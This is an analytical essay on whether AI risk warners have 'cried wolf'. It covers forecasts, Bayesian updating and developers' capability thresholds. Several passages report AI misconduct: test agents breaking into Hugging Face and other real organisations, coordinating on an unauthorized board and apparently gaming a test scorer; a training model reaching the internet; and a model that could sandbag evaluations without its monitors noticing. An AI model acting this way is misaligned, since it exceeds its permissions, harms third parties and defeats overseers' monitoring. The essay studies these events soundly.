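In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It published a small version and withheld the full one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model for misleading news, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. None of these is a catastrophe, and the company wrote that it was "not sure" that withholding the full model was "the right decision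 today".

The decision was a precaution, and OpenAI relaxed it in stages. It released the full model in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledging that it could not see every threat. OpenAI's longer account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), also cites the model's benefits and discussions with other researchers as reasons for publishing.

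Withholding GPT-2 probably did little to prevent misuse. Other groups had released larger models by November, and OpenAI had said from the start that some researchers could reproduce its work. A more likely reason for the limited misuse is that GPT-2 wrote too unreliably to help propagandists much. The warning was early rather than wrong, since OpenAI has reported propagandists and fraudsters using its later models since 2024.

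Critics objected to how OpenAI had given the warning. EFF, a digital rights group, criticized it for hinting at dangers without backing them up, and VentureBeat pointed out that outsiders could not fully verify the results. Oren Etzioni, who ran a rival laboratory, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create them. He was in effect describing a drill, and Rigos and colleagues advise announcing drills beforehand. OpenAI did call its decision an experiment, but many people remember it as a claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

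In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute hoped companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. The institute also admits there that it may be wrong to expect AI to match the best humans sooner than many people thought.

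The letter, too, called for a precaution and did not predict that the next models would be disastrous. The leading laboratories kept training more powerful models, and no catastrophe followed. The warning wasn't self-negating, since the pause it requested never happened. But the lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that the request was unreasonable, because a small chance of disaster might have justified it.

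Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence contains no date or probability, and the press release applies it to "advanced, future AI systems", so events have hardly tested it.

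Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a United States Senate subcommittee that AI systems could already fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, saw "a substantial risk" that in two to three years they would be able to fill in all of them, unless appropriate guardrails were in place.

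That period ended in July 2026. Nobody is known to have carried out a large biological attack with AI's help, but Amodei's warning was about what AI systems would be able to do. Developers also added guardrails, so his condition was only partly met. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. By the company's account, the danger had grown, but less than he had feared.

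### Forecasts with dates

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and said it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The case for acting urgently depends on such forecasts of how fast AI will improve, although this one was not a warning of disaster.

The prediction failed. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, read the prediction charitably, as applying only to Anthropic, and still judged it probably false. A month after the deadline, AI was writing roughly half of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to their shared programs. Amodei had called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly.

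In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool, claimed AI now wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Yet *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, puts the share for May at over 80%. If that means less than 90%, the prediction had still not come true at Amodei's own company eight months after the deadline. The discrepancy supports Redwood Research's advice not to put much trust in Amodei's offhand statements and to ask for precise, official figures.

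*AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, is closer to a warning. In it, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and far surpasses humans by the end of that year, and in one of the two endings it wipes out humanity. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Lifland, one of the forecasters, says the dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. So even Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that these developments would take longer.

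AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened. The table shows three of the measures.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation of a leading AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |

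Overall, the forecasters found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They were grading their own predictions, and the figure depends on how they grouped the measures, since a simple average of all the predictions gives 75%. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved their forecast for the jump to superhuman AI from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

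People become suspicious when a predicted date keeps moving, but the speed at which it moves helps show whether the event is getting closer. If progress continues at 65% of the expected pace, the event still happens, but late, whereas if the date moves back a year every year, the event is getting no closer. A single revision is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

Forecasters have overestimated some AI developments and underestimated others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that American limits on chip exports, and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy, would arrive much later than they did. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that forecasters overestimated benchmark scores for 2025. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, one forecaster was somewhat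 too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

Anthropic's boldest forecast is not yet due. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6% and proposed calling the forecast false if AI obviously can't automate research and office work by July 2027.

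That low estimate relied partly on a trend under which AI would be able to complete 16-hour programming tasks half of the time by the end of 2026. METR, which measures this, put an Anthropic model at 16 hours or more in March 2026, though it considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The forecast may well fail, but progress on this measure has been faster than the sceptical estimate assumed.

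### The accusation and the replies

This history gives serious grounds to doubt the people issuing these warnings. Companies and campaigners have warned about successive models for seven years, and hundreds of millions of people have used those models without a catastrophe. When a forecast's date approaches, the forecasters move it. The companies can gain from alarm, because a product described as powerful enough to end the world may attract investors, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more. The companies also control much of the evidence. Outsiders could not test the full GPT-2 in February 2019, and nobody outside Anthropic can count its code.

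If AI companies profit from alarm, people are right to discount their warnings even if no earlier warning was false, as in Rigos and colleagues' evacuation game. But companies have a reason to avoid alarm too, since it invites regulation and frightens customers. Profit is also a poor explanation for the warnings of Hinton, who left his job at Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

People who defend the warners often begin with the cost-loss rule, because it can justify warning of a terrible disaster even when most such warnings will be false. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* makes the same argument with a boy who announces a 5% chance of a wolf on each of three days. The villagers take two quiet days as proof that he is an alarmist, and on the third day the wolf eats them. The parable wrongly includes H1N1 influenza among the outbreaks that never became pandemics.

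A reader of the parable suggested distinguishing a warning that a wolf may come some evening from a warning that one may be in the village now. Most AI warnings so far are of the first kind, so an uneventful model release does not contradict them. But people can't keep up an emergency response for years, so a warning of this kind is mainly an argument for lasting safeguards.

The cost-loss argument justifies warnings stated with a low probability, but not a confident prediction that names a date and turns out to be wrong. Some of its proponents accept this, and want everyone's predictions collected and scored so that people can judge anyone who issues warnings by their long-term record.

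Another reply is that there are no failed predictions to point to. In late 2024 a writer who sympathizes with the warners looked for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and asked for examples on Twitter. No one replied with one, but the request reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic, so it could easily have missed some. People did point to proposals from 2023 for strict controls on models no more powerful than some already in public use. Proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster, but anyone who would restrict a model must think it dangerous enough to justify restricting it. Years of harmless use are some evidence that these proposals set the threshold too low.

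That search came before the forecasts of 2025. Amodei's prediction about code was specific and had a deadline, and it failed. The scenario in *AI 2027* is behind schedule. Neither predicted a catastrophe by now, so the narrow defence still holds, but anyone who used those dates to argue for urgency should lose some credibility. The same writer accepted that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the whole movement cried wolf.

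Sceptics also compare warnings about AI to earlier technology scares, most often the year 2000 bug. Programmers feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong, partly because the warning had prompted years of software repairs. But countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures, so the danger was probably smaller than many people feared. The comparison with AI is limited because programmers knew how to fix two-digit dates, whereas researchers do not agree on how to keep a very capable AI system under control.

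### How much a quiet year should count

Bayes' rule shows how much credibility a warner should lose when nothing happens. Suppose someone thinks a sceptic and a warner are equally likely to be right. The sceptic puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year, and the warner puts it at 10%. Three years without a catastrophe had a probability of 0.9³, or 73%, if the warner is right and 0.99³, or 97%, if the sceptic is. Belief in the warner should therefore fall from 50% to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.97), or about 43%. The table repeats the calculation for warners who give other figures.

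| Warner's estimate of the yearly risk | Belief in the warner after three quiet years | After ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 47% |
| 10% | 43% | 28% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |

Someone who warns of a 50% chance of disaster each year has lost nearly all credibility after three quiet years, and deserves to. Someone who puts the chance at 10% has lost only a little, and it would take 23 quiet years to bring belief in her down to 10%. To judge them fairly, an audience has to remember which probability each gave, and headlines that turn "a 10% chance" into "AI will kill us" make that difficult.

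Some estimates are so low that even a decade would barely test them. Redwood Research's post about code puts the chance that AI systems take over the world within ten years at about 20%. If a reader initially thought this estimate and a sceptic's estimate of 1% were equally likely to be right, ten years without a takeover would lower their belief in the 20% estimate only from 50% to about 45%.

A decision depends on the risk in the coming year, which often changes less than the warner's reputation. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the average is 5.5% at the start and 4.9% after three quiet years. A precaution that is worthwhile above 2% is therefore still worthwhile. If the warner had said 50% instead of 10%, she would be discredited after those three years, but the remaining 11% chance that she is right would still put the risk at 6.6%.

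The calculation changes if the danger comes mainly from later systems. Suppose the warner and the sceptic agree that present systems carry a risk of 0.1% a year. The warner thinks it will rise to 20% once AI can do AI research without human help, and the sceptic thinks it will rise to 1%. Quiet years before that point are equally likely on both views, so no number of them should change anyone's mind about who is right. If the systems then arrive and three quiet years follow, someone who gave the warner a 50% chance of being right should lower it to about 35%.

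This logic is sound, but it also protects the warner from being proved wrong. After those three years she can say that she meant the next generation of systems, and the test starts again. A sceptic who says that engineers will solve any problem when it arises is protected in the same way. A forecast of extinction can also never be recorded as correct, since nobody would be left to record it, so the record of such forecasts can contain only false alarms.

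People who issue warnings can make them easier to check by stating in advance which capability would be dangerous and what should happen before AI reaches it. Anthropic gave few such milestones for its forecast that AI would reach the Nobel level by March 2027, so Redwood Research worked backwards from the forecast to derive some. Anthropic's engineers would need to be working about five times faster by September 2026, and AI would need to do virtually all of their work by December. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This share is not directly comparable with Redwood's milestones, but such figures let people check a forecast of a catastrophe long before the predicted date.

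### Agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026 some warnings about losing control of AI stopped being purely hypothetical. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that agents it had been testing for hacking ability were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

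On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One model's malicious software package had run on 15 systems. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI systems with more autonomy might become increasingly hard to control, and the pause letter raised the same fear. The incidents support this concern on a small scale. OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended.

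The incidents provide much less support for the warnings of extinction. The agents were taking hacking tests, and the barriers around them failed. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scorer worked, which is very different from a plan to seize power. People discovered the intrusions and acted to contain them, and there are no reports of deaths. The incidents also don't show whether Amodei's or Kokotajlo's dates are right.

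Suppose the warner with the 10% estimate had given such incidents a 60% chance by 2026, and the sceptic had given them 20%. The incidents would triple the odds in the warner's favour and raise belief in her from 43% to 69%, more than offsetting the three quiet years. These percentages are invented, and few people on either side wrote theirs down beforehand. One sceptic did publish a forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which says that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of that year, beyond the hype-driven scares already present in 2025. Hundreds of agents attacking a company without permission would seem to count as scary, but the author could reasonably disagree, so vague wording makes sceptics' forecasts hard to disprove too.

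A British government test gives better evidence about later systems. The AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that in 29% of simulated runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, carried out an attack that nobody had requested. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if the share kept rising with capability, that would support the claim that later systems will be more dangerous, without the need to wait for a disaster.

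The complaint that companies control the evidence also does not fully fit these incidents. The victim of the July attack made the first public report of it, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Companies can exaggerate their products' power, but they can also fail to notice or disclose what those products have done.

### Have people stopped listening?

A cry-wolf effect would make people respond less to new warnings. The best comparison over time comes from Pew Research Center surveys, which found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Concern rose 14 points in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, and fell only two points over the next two years, which were quiet.

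That is weak evidence against a large cry-wolf effect, because the question covers jobs, privacy and everything else people dislike about AI. Growing worry about those could hide a loss of faith in warnings of catastrophe. The extinction statement's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, but a single poll cannot show whether opinion has changed.

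Politicians have not obviously tired of the subject either. TRT World quotes Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July 2023 hearing, telling his colleagues that "the experts building these systems are warning of human extinction". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at that hearing, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. But he was responding to an actual break-in, so the investigation doesn't show how he would have treated another warning on its own.

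The reaction to Amodei's latest warning has the same problem. On 12 September 2026 he published an essay calling for an industry slowdown, outside evaluators inside the companies, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed managing, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies and promised never to "stifle" AI.

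None of those reported responses mentions earlier warnings that did not come true. Such warnings could still have influenced Trump without his saying so, but the economy and competition with China also gave him reasons to resist a slowdown. Those who agreed with Amodei had just seen two months of incidents, and some of them run companies that might benefit if everyone slowed down together.

No study appears to have isolated a cry-wolf effect for AI. An experiment could come closer by showing one randomly chosen group the predicted dates that passed and the releases that proved uneventful, showing another group nothing, and then giving both the same new warning. It would need a third group that sees the probabilities the warners originally gave, because students in Bolton and Katok's study forgave wrong forecasts more readily when they knew how uncertain the forecasts had been.

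## Capability thresholds at AI developers: acting on what cannot be ruled out

AI developers can act on a warning without persuading the public first, because they control their own models. Several have published safety frameworks that list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each ability would require. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each added safeguards under these frameworks before they knew whether a model had the relevant ability.

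### How a framework sets off an alarm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give, in creating a known biological threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, while a Critical one needs them even during development.

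An earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI removed because they played no part in its decisions. The United States, by contrast, kept green and blue terrorism alert levels for nine years without using either.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, and for each one it chooses in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached a capability level. A group of senior staff reviews the results, can ask for slower tests by outside experts, and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The group also uses its own judgement, so no score raises the level automatically.

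Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar structure in 2025, with numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL). Anthropic had to adopt a higher level's safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was sufficiently far below it.

The cost-loss rule shows why a developer might want such a low threshold. Suppose safeguards cost $500 million a year, including lost business, and would avert half of a $200 billion loss. They are worthwhile if the annual chance of that loss exceeds 0.5%. If a model with the dangerous ability would create a 5% chance of the loss each year, the developer should act once the model is 10% likely to have the ability.

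However, "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability. Taken literally, the phrase would apply to almost any capable model, and neither company seems to have said how small a chance it would ignore.

### Biology in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed these safeguards, because it had clearly outperformed the previous model on important tests. In one test from the model's system card, people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later found that the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

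In July OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks by itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says there was no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice do severe harm. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while o3, an earlier model, averaged 1.5. But it did no better than o3 on hard virology questions, and other experts found that it made errors that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months.

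OpenAI mainly argued that recent improvements had each looked minor but could together take a model over the threshold. This is a good reason to act early, because a company that compares each model only with the one before might never see a change large enough to count as an alarm.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, released in February 2026, provides better evidence from a randomized trial in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic material. The main endpoint was completing the core sequence of tasks. Four people (5.2%) completed it in the group with AI assistance, and five (6.6%) did in the group with only the internet.

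With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with AI nearly tripling the success rate. It is still some evidence against a large effect, because it is about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if AI doubles the success rate. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability they give a doubling from 50% to 28%. The results on individual tasks slightly favor the view that AI helps. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and its success on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's in a pooled estimate, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

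The trial therefore can't prove that the precautions of 2025 were false alarms. It also measured ordinary novices over a few weeks, while the experts who tested ChatGPT agent were most worried about a resourceful, persistent novice. The companies had to decide before the results existed. At a threshold of 10%, most alarms would be false even if the companies judged the evidence perfectly.

The trial also does not show that the precautions were justified. The encouraging results on individual tasks could be due to chance, and the thresholds describe more than help with single steps. No known biological attack has used these models, but that would be true whether the safeguards had stopped attackers, the models were too weak, or nobody had tried.

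Both developers have meanwhile kept their safeguards in place. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in biology a month after giving ChatGPT agent the same rating, again without definitive evidence, and has treated GPT-5's successors the same way. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 later in 2025. The trial is an even weaker reason to remove the safeguards from these later models, because they were more capable.

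### Cybersecurity in 2026

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important security flaws. In November 2025 the company judged its latest programming model to be below that level but expected other models to reach it soon. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the scores of OpenAI's models on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

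GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It passed three tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications, and a long attack on a simulated network. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, partly because the simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders.

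Tests of this kind are much better at ruling out a danger than at confirming it. Suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that a model is High, every High model passes, and 30% of the others pass too. A failure lowers the chance to zero, but a pass raises it only to 45%.

The rating also rested on a narrow difference. OpenAI had left the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was less consistent. The two models did equally well on the puzzles and scored 90% and 87% on the web applications, a gap of about one challenge in 34. Any fixed threshold will sometimes separate two models that are nearly the same, so the change of level is a poor measure of how much the danger had grown.

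Public statements can leave out this uncertainty. Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman as calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", although OpenAI's system card said the company couldn't be certain of that. People who heard only Altman's statement could later accuse OpenAI of a false alarm, even though the system card never claimed that the model had definitely reached that level.

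By August OpenAI had assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This supports having safeguards ready in 2026. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was really High, but if it wasn't, the precaution was probably only a few months early.

The next alarm came on 7 August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in GPT-6 Astra, then still in development. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did with tools.

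On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In trials with experts, it also broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

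Later evidence supports this precaution more clearly than the other three, and it took less than four weeks. The main reservation is that OpenAI both ran and judged the tests. The threshold requires success against "many" well-defended systems, but the examples involve only a browser and an operating system. The software's maintainers can at least confirm whether the two unknown flaws were real.

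### What the precautions cost

Safeguards burden legitimate users first. After the February rating, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said that automated monitors would send suspicious requests to a less capable model, and that this should affect very little traffic. Astra's safeguards go further and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security. Only a small group of testers got the model's full hacking abilities at first, so most of the defenders who could have used them to repair their own systems had to wait.

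When a threat is rare, many mistaken stops are unavoidable. Suppose one task in 100,000 is a real attack, and a monitor stops 95% of attacks and 0.1% of legitimate tasks. It will stop about 105 legitimate tasks for every attack it stops. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, though its *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra itself refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

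The pauses in training were a response to the summer's break-ins as well as to Astra's abilities.

| 2026 | What OpenAI paused |
|---|---|
| From July | Running advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, until each use met new controls |
| July to August | Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on models intended for release, for two weeks |
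| Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run |
| Until 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security work had caused "great cost and delays", without giving a sum. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI paused training in September after a model in training reached the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company then resumed training with no internet access.

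It is hard to measure how much ground OpenAI lost to its rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, so the loss was probably modest. A longer delay could lose it far more ground, because customers and researchers may not come back. Rivals do not always press ahead, though. Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026) notes that Anthropic had cut off its most capable models from the internet during training two weeks before OpenAI announced the same policy.

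### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while others carry on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may be less safe. It also said that some safeguards needed for the most dangerous models would be beyond any single company. In place of the pledge, it promised regular public reports on risk and a published plan for improving safety. A pledge that a company would break under pressure also does little good, and may mislead people who rely on it.

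The argument against the change is that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, and competition creates that disadvantage. If every company will pause only when it is well ahead, their pledges can never bind more than one of them. The unconditional pledge also gave Anthropic a strong reason to finish its safeguards in time.

Arithmetic partly supports both sides. If three companies each create a 3% risk of disaster a year, a pause by one cuts the total from about 9% to about 6%. The world benefits greatly, but the company that pauses bears the whole burden, and the benefit shrinks if the others speed up. The case for dropping the pledge is therefore strongest if keeping it would mean a long pause by one company, and much weaker if it would mean a pause of a few weeks, which OpenAI has since shown a company can withstand.

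OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do this, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the other developer.

### Can there be a fire alarm for AI?

Since Anthropic dropped the pledge, its response to an alarm has depended on what other companies do. The companies could respond together more easily if they all recognized the same alarm, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that they never will.

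Yudkowsky began with an experiment by Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% reported it when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm's main use is to make it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no such signal before AI matched human abilities in general. He thought experts would disagree about each advance, and anyone who reacted early would look foolish.

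Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that she doubted fear of embarrassment explains as much as Yudkowsky thought. She pointed out that groups often deal with serious risks without any single moment of alarm, as evidence builds up and more people discuss it openly. She saw the lack of a fire alarm as a reason to make it easier for people to voice concern, and to build partial alarms.

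Capability thresholds are partial alarms of this kind, and so far they fit Grace's view better than Yudkowsky's. On 7 August OpenAI acted within a day on evidence it could not yet confirm, without waiting for experts to agree. But it was responding to its own alarm about its own model, and Anthropic saw no need to slow down that month. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for an industry-wide pause, where each company needs to know the others will stop too.

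### Deciding the response beforehand

Holden Karnofsky, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), proposed that developers and governments agree in advance on what they will do if a model gains a particular ability. People who think the ability is decades away lose little by accepting such a commitment, since they expect never to have to keep it. Agreeing in advance also settles the argument about cost before a company has a finished product waiting for release.

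The commitments so far leave the companies a lot of room. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, complains that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. A precautionary rating also makes it unclear whether a model has officially reached a threshold. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of changing an earlier promise around the release of Opus 4. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it was only treating Opus 4 as if it might need ASL-3.

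The same question arises for Astra. In its framework, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August it kept developing Astra under stricter controls. That is consistent with the rule only if a model for which OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical capability does not count as Critical, or if the new controls were already adequate. OpenAI also promised in the framework to publish an update before any model reached that level. It said on 18 August that it would revise the document, but does not seem to have published a new version before it released Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release, so the company probably now follows practices that its written rules do not yet include.

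Laws now limit this freedom a little. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. The Californian law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They can still raise their own thresholds, but they must publicly give reasons within 30 days for any material change.

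Fixed triggers also depend on tests that may stop working. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately on evaluations, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. There is no sign that Astra does this unprompted. If a future model did, a low score would no longer rule out a dangerous capability, and the developer would be taking reassurance from the lack of a warning when the source of warnings was not working, as Elazar may have done in 1973. Under its framework, OpenAI would then use a test that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

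The September incident tested rules that OpenAI had set in August. Under those rules, a serious alert pages the safety and security teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Infobae reports that the monitors detected the model's internet access within 15 minutes, but that the training run continued for another two and a half hours. The alarm worked, but unless someone had classed the alert as less serious, the agreed response came about two hours late. The monitors on the public version of Astra stop a suspicious task automatically, without waiting for a team to decide, and some users can then review the action and let the task continue.
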